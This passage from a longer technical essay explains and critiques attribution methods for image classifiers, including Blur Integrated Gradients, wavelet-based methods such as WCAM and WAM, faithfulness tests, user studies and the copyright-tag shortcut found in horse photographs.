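Stopping the integral at two blur levels gives each pixel's contribution for that band of scales. Adding these contributions over all pixels gives a simple result. For a coarser level $t_a$ and a finer level $t_b$,

$$\sum_p\int_{t_a}^{t_b}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial L_p}\frac{\partial L_p}{\partial t}\,dt=\int_{t_a}^{t_b}\frac{d f_c}{dt}\,dt=f_c\big(L(t_b)\big)-f_c\big(L(t_a)\big).$$

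A band's total is the score at the finer blur minus the score at the coarser blur. Suppose a cat photograph scores −1 when fully blurred, 2 at a blur width of $\sigma=\sqrt t=4$ pixels, and 6 when sharp. The coarse band then contributes 2 − (−1) = 3 and the fine band 6 − 2 = 4. They add up to 7, the difference between the sharp and fully blurred scores, because the score at $\sigma=4$ cancels.

The totals per scale therefore require no gradients, which serve only to distribute each total over the pixels. Three runs of the classifier are enough for two bands. Opposite effects can also partly cancel within a band. If the score at $\sigma=8$ is 5, the coarse band consists of a gain of 6 followed by a loss of 3.

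Scales can share evidence, just as regions can. Let $c$ and $f$ be the visible shares of a cat's outline and its fur, each between 0 and 1, and let the score be $2c+f+cf$. The outline alone is worth 2, the fur alone 1, and the two together 4. Sharpening a blurred image brings in the outline first, which adds 2, and then the fur, which adds another 2. The fur gets the extra point from the $cf$ term because fine detail always comes last. A path that began with the fur would give the fur 1 and the outline 3. If either the outline or the fur were enough for the full score, Blur Integrated Gradients would give the outline all the credit.

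### Dogs, bridges, eyes and violins

Xu and colleagues applied the method to Inception-ResNet-v2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Most of the contribution for "steel arch bridge" accumulated between blur widths of 6 and 3 pixels, and most of the contribution for "Maltese dog" between 3 and 0. Xu and colleagues argue that the smaller size of dogs does not explain this difference, because a dog fills about as much of an ImageNet photograph as a bridge does. They show an example of each.

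This answers the objection about size, but the list of classes may also explain part of the difference. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and the method follows the class probability instead of the class score. A blurred white dog could already score high for "Maltese dog" and equally high for several other breeds, so the probability would rise only when fine detail separates the breeds. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network needs this detail to tell the breeds apart. Repeating the analysis with class scores would show whether the evidence for the dog itself also comes from fine detail.

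They also examined a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. In one image, integrated gradients with a random baseline highlighted a bright spot caused by overexposure, while Blur Integrated Gradients marked the lesions but not the spot. A doctor would prefer the second map, but the network may have used the spot. Across 141 retina images, Blur Integrated Gradients matched annotators' outlines of lesions slightly better than the other methods on one measure (0.831 versus 0.828 for the next best) but did worse than several of them on another.

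A sound classifier labeled a violin recording both "music" and "violin". High frequencies contributed positively to "violin" and low frequencies negatively, while the pattern for "music" was reversed. This finding is useful, but ordinary integrated gradients could also have produced it, because the frequencies come from positions in the spectrogram, a picture with pitch on one axis and time on the other. As the blur increased, the predicted label changed from violin to synthesizer, then to singing bowl, sine wave and silence.

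Xu and colleagues take such plausible sequences as a sign that the path is natural. To test this on photographs, they took 50 correctly classified images from each of 100 classes and recorded the last wrong label before the classifier settled on the right one. They then counted the steps between the two labels in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. The average distance was 8.59 for the blur path and 9.17 for a fade from a random baseline. The blur path's advantage was only just significantly greater than 0.25 steps, with a test statistic of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660.

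Distance in meaning is also a questionable measure here. For lemons, the most frequent last wrong label was "ping-pong ball" on the blur path and "jackfruit" on the fade path. Jackfruit is closer to lemon in the tree, but a ping-pong ball looks more like a lemon.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the blur path favours shape, while a fade from a grey-level copy favours colour. In a photograph of a baboon, Blur Integrated Gradients emphasised the shape of the head and limbs, and the fade emphasised the pink face and rump. Both maps explain the same prediction, so neither shows whether the network relied more on colour or on shape.

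### Does blur only remove structure?

The main argument for the blur path comes from scale-space theory, which derives the Gaussian kernel from a few axioms, such as that it must treat all directions alike. The relevant axiom, causality, is that blurring never makes a local maximum brighter or a local minimum darker. Xu and colleagues conclude that blur only destroys features, so any drop in the score comes from lost information, not an artefact.

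The axiom holds for Gaussian blur, but the conclusion goes too far. According to Lindeberg, blurring can't increase the number of local extrema in a one-dimensional signal, but it may in an image, where the only guarantee is that existing extrema don't become stronger. Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with $x^2+1$, which has only one variable, so the stronger guarantee applies to it.

Kuijper and Florack (2001), in *The relevance of non-generic events in scale space models*, cite a proof by Damon that new extremes are a normal result of blurring images, not a product of noise or rounding errors. Written for the variance $t$, a version of their formula for such an event is

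$$L(x,y;t)=x^3-3xt-6xy^2-y^2-t .$$

It satisfies the diffusion equation, with $t$ measured from the event. Near the origin, the image is flat only where $y=0$ and $x^2=t$. No such point exists while $t$ is negative, but two appear once $t$ is slightly positive, a new maximum at $x=-\sqrt t$ and a saddle point at $x=\sqrt t$.

A white swan on dark water shows how this can happen. Suppose the brightness rises steadily from the head along the neck to the body, so that only the body has a maximum. Because the neck is thin, blurring darkens it most, which opens a dark gap and makes the head a separate maximum. No existing maximum has become brighter, so the axiom still holds. Kuijper and Florack add that people rarely find such events in practice, so they probably have little effect on most attributions.

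More commonly, blur moves structures. Lindeberg shows in *Behaviour of image structures in scale-space* that blobs can disappear, merge and split under blur, and that there is no fixed limit on how far a local extremum can drift over a given range of blur. A coarse contribution therefore belongs to a blurred blob, which may be in a different place from the part that produced it.

Blurring an image can create new evidence for the classifier even when it creates no new extremes. When the lemon turns into a ping-pong ball, for example, blur removes the texture of the peel, and the resulting smoothness raises the probability of "ping-pong ball". This is part of the reason the probability of "lemon" falls.

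If a network gives a blurred photograph of a bridge a low score only because it was trained on sharp photographs, and the arch is still clearly visible, the method wrongly attributes the drop in score to the loss of fine detail. Fine-tuning a copy of the network on blurred photographs would show how large this effect is, but the copy would be a different classifier and might rely on different features.

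### Masking wavelet coefficients

Wavelets make it possible to remove one scale and leave both finer and coarser ones in place. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as local averages and differences at several sizes. The simplest kind, the Haar transform, works on blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. Take the block

$$\begin{pmatrix}9&5\\7&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block's average is 6. The left column averages 2 more than this and the right column 2 less, while the top row averages 1 more and the bottom row 1 less. There is no diagonal difference. The four numbers 6, 2, 1 and 0 are enough to restore the block exactly. Setting the 2 to zero and reversing the transform gives a block with 7s in the top row and 5s in the bottom row, which removes the left-right contrast but keeps the top-bottom contrast.

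The program then applies the same step to the grid of averages, which is half as wide, and repeats this for as many levels as required. The differences, called detail coefficients, each have a level, a position and an orientation. Those at the first level describe structures of 1 to 2 pixels, those at the second 2 to 4 pixels, and those at the third 4 to 8 pixels.

*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Wavelet Scale Attribution Method, or WCAM, which measures how much the output depends on these coefficients. WCAM arranges all the coefficients of a 224 by 224 pixel image in one square and lays a grid of 28 by 28 cells over it. Each cell holds 8 by 8 coefficients, which cover 16 by 16 pixels at the finest level and 64 by 64 at the third. WCAM weakens the coefficients in each cell by a quasi-random amount, reverses the transform,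 and runs the classifier on the resulting image.

The importance of cell $k$ is its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the classifier's output that involves this cell, alone or together with others. To estimate it, the program draws $N$ pairs of random masks $A_j$ and $B_j$. The mask $C_j^{(k)}$ equals $A_j$ except in cell $k$, where it takes its value from $B_j$. If $f(A_j)$ is the output for the image under mask $A_j$, and $V$ the variance of these outputs, then

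$$S_k=\frac{1}{2NV}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[f(A_j)-f\big(C_j^{(k)}\big)\Big]^2 .$$

With 784 cells and the recommended $N=8$, one explanation requires $8\times(784+2)=6{,}288$ runs. Kasmi and colleagues identify this amount of computation as the method's main limitation. Danese and colleagues measured a computation time of 45,939 seconds, almost 13 hours, on a whole microscope slide.

Because the formula squares the differences, a cell that lowers the score gets the same index as one that raises it by the same amount. Each joint effect is also counted in full for every cell involved, so the indices need not sum to a fixed total. They therefore rank scales and places without dividing the class score among them.

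In a photograph of a fox, the ear and a hind leg mattered. At the ear, the important coefficients were detail of 1 to 2 pixels, probably fur, and detail of 2 to 4 pixels in two orientations, which Kasmi and colleagues read as the shape of the ear. At the leg, only structures of 4 to 8 pixels mattered. An ordinary heat map would mark both places without showing this difference in scale. "Fur" and "shape" are interpretations, since the transform records only size, place and orientation.

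In aerial photographs, pixels have a known size on the ground. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies WCAM to a network that detects solar panels in images with pixels of about 10 centimetres. A panel was important at three scales, while a nearby pool mattered only at 4 to 8 pixels, or 40 to 80 centimetres. Most pools are several metres wide, so the network probably responded to the pool's edge or something in it rather than its overall size.

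Averaged over images, WCAM also shows that networks trained with adversarial examples (images altered to cause errors) or other distortions relied more on coarse scales than conventionally trained networks did. This agrees with earlier studies that filtered frequencies out of whole images.

Kasmi and colleagues took 50 images from each of 20 ImageNet classes, added up each image's indices by level and orientation, and compared the resulting profiles. Unexpectedly, two images of the same class differed about as much as two images chosen at random from all of ImageNet, and the differences were larger than sampling noise could explain. The dog and bridge examples therefore call for caution, because the profile of one photograph may be a poor guide to the profile of another of the same class.

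### Blur width and wavelet level

Blur width and wavelet level can be roughly compared because both measure the size of structures. Gaussian blur reduces the contrast of regular stripes with a wavelength of $\lambda$ pixels by a factor of $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$. At $\sigma=3$, light and dark stripes that are each 8 pixels wide ($\lambda=16$) lose half their contrast. This wavelength is the upper limit of the third wavelet level, and doubling the blur width moves the limit up by one level. The dog's evidence, between $\sigma=3$ and 0, therefore corresponds roughly to the first three levels, and the bridge's evidence, between $\sigma=6$ and 3, corresponds roughly to the fourth.

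The match is only approximate because blur has no sharp cutoff. At $\sigma=3$, stripes 4 pixels wide keep 6 percent of their contrast and stripes 16 pixels wide keep 84 percent. Blur can be set to any width, whereas each wavelet level doubles the scale of the last, but wavelets separate orientations and can remove coarser structure while keeping fine detail. However, removing a photograph's middle scales makes it as unlike the training data as blurring it does.

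### Integrated gradients on wavelet coefficients

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, combine the two approaches in the Wavelet Attribution Method, or WAM. If $z$ lists the image's wavelet coefficients, $z_0$ those of the baseline, and $W^{-1}$ is the inverse transform, the contribution of coefficient $k$ is

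$$a_k=(z_k-z_{0,k})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(W^{-1}(z_0+\alpha(z-z_0))\big)}{\partial z_k}\,d\alpha .$$

These are ordinary integrated gradients with coefficients in place of pixels. The contributions can be positive or negative and add up to the score minus the baseline's score, so they give an exact total for each level. Kasmi and colleagues limit this guarantee to smooth wavelets and exclude the Haar wavelet. The restriction seems unnecessary, because the inverse transform for any wavelet only multiplies coefficients by fixed numbers and adds the results.

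For the same reason, a straight path between coefficients is also a straight path between images. WAM fades the whole picture in from the baseline, as ordinary integrated gradients do, and then groups the result by scale instead of by pixel. All scales grow stronger together, so no scale comes first. This changes how the methods divide shared evidence. For the cat with the score $2c+f+cf$, they give:

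| Method | Outline | Fur | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients on wavelet coefficients | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Total Sobol index, with each part shown half the time | 0.74 | 0.29 | 1.03 |

The first two rows divide the same score of 4, and both satisfy completeness. The path determines whether the fur counts as much as the outline. The third row contains shares of variation, and squaring makes the outline look more dominant than in either of the first two.

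WAM confirms the earlier result about training. On average over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a conventionally trained ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ones did. However, when Kasmi and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, its explanations still put more weight on coarse scales. They attribute this to a general bias of neural networks toward low frequencies. Another possible cause is that the formula multiplies each gradient by its coefficient, and photographs usually have much larger coefficients at coarse scales. A profile dominated by coarse scales therefore does not by itself show that the network learned to use them. Comparing it with the profile of an untrained network, or of a differently trained one, is more informative.

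The choice of wavelet also affects which features the attribution highlights. For the same image and network, Haar wavelets emphasise abrupt edges, while the smoother Daubechies wavelets emphasise texture. Kasmi and colleagues argue that only the importance of a given scale at a given place is independent of this choice, so whether a coefficient is labelled "edge" or "texture" depends partly on the wavelet.

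WaFR, the 2026 search method by Danese and colleagues, applies wavelets to the map of patch effects instead of the photograph, so the evidence behind a coarse coefficient may still be as fine as a scratch. On large images, removing the wavelets from the regression hardly changed how well the method located the evidence.

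## Testing whether the contributions are right

For the cat with fur and an outline, one method gave the fur 2 points and another gave it 1.5. Both sets of contributions added up to the class score, so we can't use completeness to choose between them, and nobody can look up the true contributions in a trained network. Researchers therefore check for properties that correct contributions should have. For example, removing a region with a large contribution should lower the score, and a region that cannot influence the score should have a contribution of zero.

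### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the parts of an image one after another, starting with the highest contribution, and runs the classifier after every step. An insertion test starts from an image with little or no content and restores the parts in the same order. Both usually record the probability of the predicted class. If $q_k$ is this probability after $k$ of $M$ steps, the result is the area under the curve (AUC):

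$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{q_{k-1}+q_k}{2}.$$

A good attribution has a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it rises early. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests in 2018. Their version sets deleted pixels to zero but starts insertion from a blurred copy of the image, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

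Suppose a photograph has four regions, and the probability of "cat" is 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 otherwise:

| Order of importance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| left eye, right eye, ear, carpet | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| left eye, ear, carpet, right eye | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The second order wrongly puts the right eye last, and only the deletion test reveals the mistake. If the classifier needed both eyes, only the insertion test would reveal it. The insertion scores would be 0.625 for the first order and 0.125 for the second, while both deletion scores would be 0.125. An attribution should therefore do well on both tests.

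Even then, the tests check only the order of the regions. Contributions of 3.9 and 0.1 produce the same curves as contributions of 2.1 and 1.9. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) adds that the tests don't measure whether an attribution distinguishes a class from a similar one. A map for "Siamese cat" that highlights the whole cat may pass the tests, although it doesn't show why the label wasn't "Persian cat".

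### MorphoSHAP's scores

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with ten other methods on five datasets: ImageNet photographs, galaxies (Galaxy10), satellite images (EuroSAT), birds on misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) and microscope images of tissue (TissueMNIST). They averaged the results over a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. Each cell gives the deletion score, then the insertion score:

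| Method | ImageNet | Galaxy10 | EuroSAT | Waterbirds | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.253 / 0.685 | 0.258 / 0.555 | 0.453 / 0.555 | 0.420 / 0.852 | 0.174 / 0.460 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.144 / 0.435 | 0.147 / 0.572 | 0.197 / 0.277 | 0.312 / 0.818 | 0.170 / 0.215 |
| KernelSHAP on superpixels | 0.223 / 0.736 | 0.138 / 0.776 | 0.364 / 0.616 | 0.337 / 0.890 | 0.157 / 0.445 |
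| ShapBPT | 0.175 / 0.792 | 0.074 / 0.811 | 0.330 / 0.633 | 0.292 / 0.907 | 0.139 / 0.452 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.126 / 0.876 | 0.116 / 0.876 | 0.116 / 0.885 | 0.257 / 0.889 | 0.144 / 0.820 |

MorphoSHAP has the best value in seven of the ten comparisons, and ShapBPT has the best value in the other three.

On ImageNet, the two scores rank the older methods differently. Integrated gradients does better than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.144 against 0.253) but worse on insertion (0.435 against 0.685). A likely reason is that integrated gradients highlights scattered pixels, while Grad-CAM highlights a compact area. Removing scattered pixels damages the texture everywhere, so the probability falls quickly. Restoring them produces isolated specks, which the network may not recognise.

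*AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a classifier for diseased leaves, compared Grad-CAM and a second attribution method with a random pixel order. Both methods did slightly better than random on insertion (0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902) but much worse on deletion, where lower is better (0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225). The leaf fills most of the frame, so removing one compact area leaves plenty of diseased texture elsewhere. A deletion score therefore means little without a random order for comparison, preferably one that removes patches of similar size.

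The disagreement on ImageNet also comes almost entirely from one network. With the ResNet-50, integrated gradients scores 0.397 on insertion and Grad-CAM 0.705. With the other two networks, integrated gradients does better on both tests. The plain means over the three networks would be 0.553 and 0.568, nearly a tie, so the published averages must give the ResNet-50 more weight. On Waterbirds, a plain mean would even put integrated gradients ahead of MorphoSHAP on deletion, 0.224 to 0.257. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) raises another problem with such averages: curves from networks with differently calibrated probabilities can't be compared directly. It proposes normalising the areas first.

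Two other results look suspicious. With the ResNet-50, integrated gradients has identical deletion and insertion scores on EuroSAT (both 0.138) and on TissueMNIST (both 0.187). The network may give nearly the same output for any partly grey image, whichever pixels are missing, or there may be an error in the evaluation. In either case, these scores contain no information about the attribution.

### How the test favours MorphoSHAP

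MorphoSHAP computes its contributions by replacing shapes with grey, and Prabhakaran and colleagues test them by replacing shapes with the same grey. If grey patches happen to resemble something that lowers the classifier's score, this effect is included in both the contributions and the test. This gives MorphoSHAP an advantage in the test over integrated gradients, which computes its contributions without greying out shapes.

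Nobody has measured how large the advantage is. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared six fills, but they used each fill in both the method and the test and didn't include other methods, so their comparison can't show its size. MorphoSHAP's insertion score ranged from 0.786 with a black fill to 0.882 with the image's mean colour, which was the second worst fill for deletion.

The choice of fill can change which method scores best. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, Grad-CAM and a method based on a transformer's attention weights had the best deletion scores, but their order depended on the fill. The study then switched to attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore the removed patches and so needs no fill.

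The size of the steps probably matters more than the fill. Prabhakaran and colleagues remove or restore one whole shape at a time and measure progress along the curve in shapes, so a shape that covers 60 percent of the picture takes up one step, or a tenth of the curve if there are ten shapes. A method that ranks single pixels needs 60 percent of its curve to remove the same area.

Nested shapes distort the curve further. Suppose an image has four shapes, and the top-ranked one contains all the evidence. The deletion score is 0.125 and the insertion score 0.875. Adding four small, lower-ranked shapes inside the top one doubles the number of steps. Removing the small shapes after the large one doesn't change the probability, so the scores improve to 0.06 and 0.94 although the attribution is no more accurate. This fits one of Prabhakaran and colleagues' own experiments, in which letting shapes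 overlap by up to 90 percent instead of 50 improved deletion from 0.244 to 0.213 and insertion from 0.875 to 0.902. The additional shapes may also have located the evidence better, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Plotting the probability against the share of pixels removed would separate them.

That experiment used 200 images from ImageNet and EuroSAT. With the default settings, MorphoSHAP's deletion score was 0.244, about twice the 0.126 and 0.116 in the main comparison, although the insertion scores agree. Prabhakaran and colleagues don't explain the difference. A deletion score of 0.244 would be worse than that of integrated gradients, which averages 0.17 over these two datasets. MorphoSHAP's high insertion scores are therefore better supported than its low deletion scores. Neither shows that shapes are better units than superpixels until every method is tested with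 the same steps and the same fill.

### High scores for the wrong reason

An attribution method can also be trained directly on the tests, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with deletion and insertion. For one network, its insertion score was 0.568 when the test started from a black image and 0.632 when it started from a blurred one. Because the method was trained on these tests, high scores are expected, and only a different kind of test could show whether it has learned anything about the classifier beyond the classifier's reactions to altered images.

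The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map, outperformed leading methods on existing measures of faithfulness. The survey also found that insertion, deletion and two related tests often rank methods differently, and attributes this to altered images that differ from the training photographs.

Even if the restored pixels recover the score, the result may be misleading. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines whether those pixels raise the score through the same internal features as the original photograph. If a network recognised a cat by its face, an image containing only the ears and some fur could reach the same probability through other features. The attribution would then get an excellent insertion score despite missing the face.

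### Randomising the weights

Weight randomisation tests an attribution method without altering any images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) computes an attribution, replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, and recomputes the attribution. It randomises all the weights at once, one layer after another, or a single layer while the others stay intact. If the attribution hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network has learned.

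A companion test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, and its maps should differ from those of the original. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods are independent of both the weights and the training data. One is guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. Its maps are sharp and look convincing, but much of that sharpness comes from the photograph.

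A failure can also be due to the images. If every picture shows one digit on a blank background, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both show the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. It therefore combined several objects in one image, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version of the test.

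The weight randomisation test can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that any particular contribution is right. Even random noise would pass if it changed with the weights. When Teneggi and colleagues randomised all the weights of a small network, every method they compared passed, including h-Shap. This is expected for removal methods, which compute everything from the classifier's outputs.

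### Image grids and disconnected networks

Other tests use images in which the location of the evidence is known. The Grid Pointing Game arranges four photographs of different classes in a square and asks for an attribution for one of the classes. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive contribution of pixel $p$ and $x_i$ the cell that shows the class, the score is

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p}A^+(p)} .$$

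A perfect map scores 1, and a map with the same value everywhere scores 0.25. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence.

They point out that this game can penalize a correct attribution. If two cells show different breeds of dog, fur in one cell may well raise the score for the breed in the other, and an attribution that reports this loses points. Their test, DiFull, therefore rewires the network so that each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own output layer. The other three cells can't influence the score, so any contribution assigned to them is certainly wrong. (A milder version, DiPart, allows some influence across the borders.) Two opposite cells show the same class, which reveals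 whether a method highlights everything that looks like that class.

Grad-CAM can credit a region that doesn't affect the score, because it gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has the value 4 at a cat in the top left and 4 at a cat in the bottom right, but only the top left cell affects the score. The gradient is 0.2 in that cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to get a weight of 0.05, multiplies it by 4, and assigns 0.2 to each cat. LayerCAM uses a separate gradient at each position, so it assigns 0.8 to the top left cat and 0 to the other.

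Integrated gradients and other gradient methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, since the gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, because hiding a disconnected photograph does not change the output. RISE did poorly because each random mask covers parts of several cells, so disconnected pixels get some of the credit that belongs to connected ones.

On the ordinary grid, the results depended strongly on the layer. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and integrated gradients to the pixels, so Grad-CAM explains far less of the network. Rao and colleagues applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. At the input, integrated gradients put almost as much positive contribution outside the correct cell as inside it. At the last layer, its maps were about as good as Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM was poor everywhere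 except near the last layer. The usual difference in quality between the two methods therefore comes mostly from the layers at which they are applied. The same pattern appeared in all seven networks they tested.

Smoothing had a similar effect. On VGG19, a convolutional network, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM at its best layer after its pixel maps were blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide. That kernel is wider than a cell of the grid, which is 224 pixels wide, so the blurred map can show which photograph matters but can't separate an eye from an ear. A high grid score is therefore no evidence that a method places small regions correctly.

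Layer-wise relevance propagation scored well at every layer, but only with rules that favour positive inputs. Rao and colleagues explain that these rules keep the signs from the last layer down to the pixels, so the map keeps the last layer's good localisation but leaves out negative evidence from the layers in between. They also show that the method can produce different relevance maps for two networks that compute the same function, and that pixels with no influence can then receive high values. The method can therefore score well for a reason unrelated to how the network processed the pixels.

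Rao and colleagues call a good result on DiFull necessary but not sufficient. A map that marked a random spot in the connected cell would get a perfect score.

### Planted features

Researchers can also build images in which they know the relevant feature. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some of the shapes are very small, which makes them hard for coarse maps to locate. The paper defines the correct attribution as the area of the shape, on the grounds that networks with about 99 percent accuracy must be using the shape. But high accuracy doesn't show which part of the shape they use. A network could tell a square from a circle by one corner, and an attribution that marked only this corner would be faithful but score lower for missing the rest of the square.

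*FunnyNodules* (2025) tests more than location. The designer controls the attributes of its artificial medical images and the rule that determines the class from them, so researchers can test whether a network uses the intended attribute. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews an earlier design in which objects are pasted onto background scenes and every image has one label for the object and one for the scene. The correct attribution depends on which label the network learned, so a method that always highlights the object fails when the network learned the scene label.

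In all these designs, the designer knows which feature determines the label, but a trained network may have learned another way to predict it, as *XAI-Units* (2025) points out. *XAI-Units* therefore combines artificial data with networks that have hand-set weights, so the correct contributions follow from the construction. This gives the clearest answers of any test here, but only for simple behaviour, and a method that explains a handmade network correctly may still fail on a ResNet-50.

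*Feature salience* (2026) uses planted watermarks and changes in lightness to compare five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of relevance propagation, with edge filters that ignore the network. It concludes that a feature's visual prominence affects the explanations more than its usefulness for the task does. A method can therefore find a planted watermark just because it stands out. To rule this out, a benchmark needs equally prominent features that are unrelated to the label.

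### The Keypoint Emphasis Ratio

Datasets with annotated parts allow another comparison. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, introduce the Keypoint Emphasis Ratio for photographs of birds with 15 annotated parts, such as the beak. They draw a circle $C_k$ around each of the $K$ keypoints, with a radius that grows with the size of the bird. If $S(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, between 0 and 1, and $O$ is the part of the bird outside all circles, the ratio is

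$$R_{\mathrm{kp}}=\frac{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1{|C_k|}\sum_{p\in C_k}S(p)}{\frac1{|O|}\sum_{p\in O}S(p)+10^{-8}} .$$

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. If the average value is 0.6 inside the circles and 0.5 on the rest of the bird, the ratio is 1.2. A map with the same value everywhere has a ratio of 1.

Kibria and Lafond trained one vision transformer to write captions and another to name species, then trained both further to name species. With attributions that combine attention and gradients, the ratio was 1.22 for the caption-trained network and 1.13 for the other. With attention alone, the ratios were closer, at 1.11 and 1.10. They conclude that captions direct the network towards meaningful parts. The caption-trained network was slightly less accurate (84.7 against 85.7 percent).

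The ratio leaves out most of the background. In the gradient-based maps, 61 percent of the total value lay outside the bird for the caption-trained network and 69 percent for the other, yet both networks' ratios exceed 1. Kibria and Lafond report this share as a separate measure.

More importantly, the ratio measures whether a map agrees with the parts that people chose to annotate, not whether it agrees with the classifier. A part detector that never saw the classifier could reach a very high ratio. If a network recognises ducks by the water around them, a faithful map would mostly highlight water, and any highlights on the bird could fall anywhere on it. A low ratio may therefore be due to the network or to the attribution method, and the ratio alone isn't enough to determine which. Kibria and Lafond warn that such maps don't establish causes.

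### Two user studies

Wickstrøm and colleagues showed 51 people predictions for photographs of birds together with explanations. The participants knew a fair amount about AI and little about birds. They saw matching keypoints, heatmaps from KMEx, or boxes around matching parts from PIP-Net, a trained prototype network, and judged whether each prediction was correct. The last column gives the average of the two percentages:

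| Explanation | Correct predictions judged rightly | Wrong predictions judged rightly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoints | 88.2% | 35.1% | 61.6% |
| Heatmaps (KMEx) | 85.7% | 35.5% | 60.6% |
| Boxes (PIP-Net) | 77.9% | 46.1% | 62.0% |

With keypoints, people accepted 88 percent of the correct predictions and 65 percent of the wrong ones. The keypoints mainly made people more willing to accept a prediction. Someone who accepted every prediction would have an average accuracy of 50 percent across the correct and wrong ones, so all three explanations helped only a little, and about equally.

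Wickstrøm and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer. The explanations may also have contributed. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated the quality of the keypoint matches at 3.34 for correct predictions and 3.10 for wrong ones. The wings of two sparrow species look alike, so a match between them seems reasonable even when it leads to the wrong species. Participants couldn't see whether the transformer's vectors matched because of the wings or because of the branch behind them.

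In the study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, 43 people (42 according to another passage) saw only the part of a photograph that an explanation marked as most important, and chose the object from four classes or answered "not sure". For a fair comparison, every method revealed the same area as MorphoSHAP's most important shape. Participants were right in 89.7 percent of cases with MorphoSHAP, 91.7 percent with Grad-CAM, 85.6 percent with ShapBPT and 81.6 percent with a method that divides the image into rectangles. MorphoSHAP had the shortest median decision time, at 6.78 seconds, but the time differences were not statistically significant.

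Participants then saw the complete photograph with four heatmaps and picked the one or two they found clearest and most accurate. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that people preferred MorphoSHAP in 60.1 percent of trials, ShapBPT in 24.6 percent and Grad-CAM in 15.2 percent. MorphoSHAP's lead is large, but these figures are probably not shares of all trials, because they add up to 99.9 percent, with almost nothing left for the fourth heatmap or for double choices.

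The guessing task measures whether a person can recognise an object from part of a photograph. A program that cut out the object without using the classifier would do very well at it. If a classifier relied on the sea to recognise ships, a faithful explanation would show mostly water, and people would guess badly. The preference task has the same limitation, because participants could compare the heatmaps only with their own idea of what identifies the object.

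## What the attributions show and miss about a model's features

A heatmap that highlights the sea around a ship suggests that the classifier recognises ships partly by water. Confirming this requires testing the classifier on other images, such as the same ship with the water replaced or a ship on dry land, to see whether the score falls. Some well-known discoveries made with attribution maps have passed a test of this kind, while others are supported only by the maps.

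### The tag on the horse photographs

Bach and colleagues compared two classifiers on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs long used as a benchmark. One classifier used Fisher vectors, and the other was a deep network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs. They measured average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks the photographs of a class above all others. The deep network scored far higher on sheep (74 against 50 percent) but only slightly higher on horses (82 against 80 percent), so by this measure both seemed to have learned to recognise horses.

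Relevance propagation, which traces a score back to the pixels, gave a different result. In one photograph of a horse, the deep network's relevance lay on the animal, while nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by largely the same group, reports such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The tags appeared in both the training and test photographs, so a test score could not reveal that the classifier relied on them.

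The group then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner vanished and the rest of the map stayed the same. The deep network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it recognised one in the edited version.

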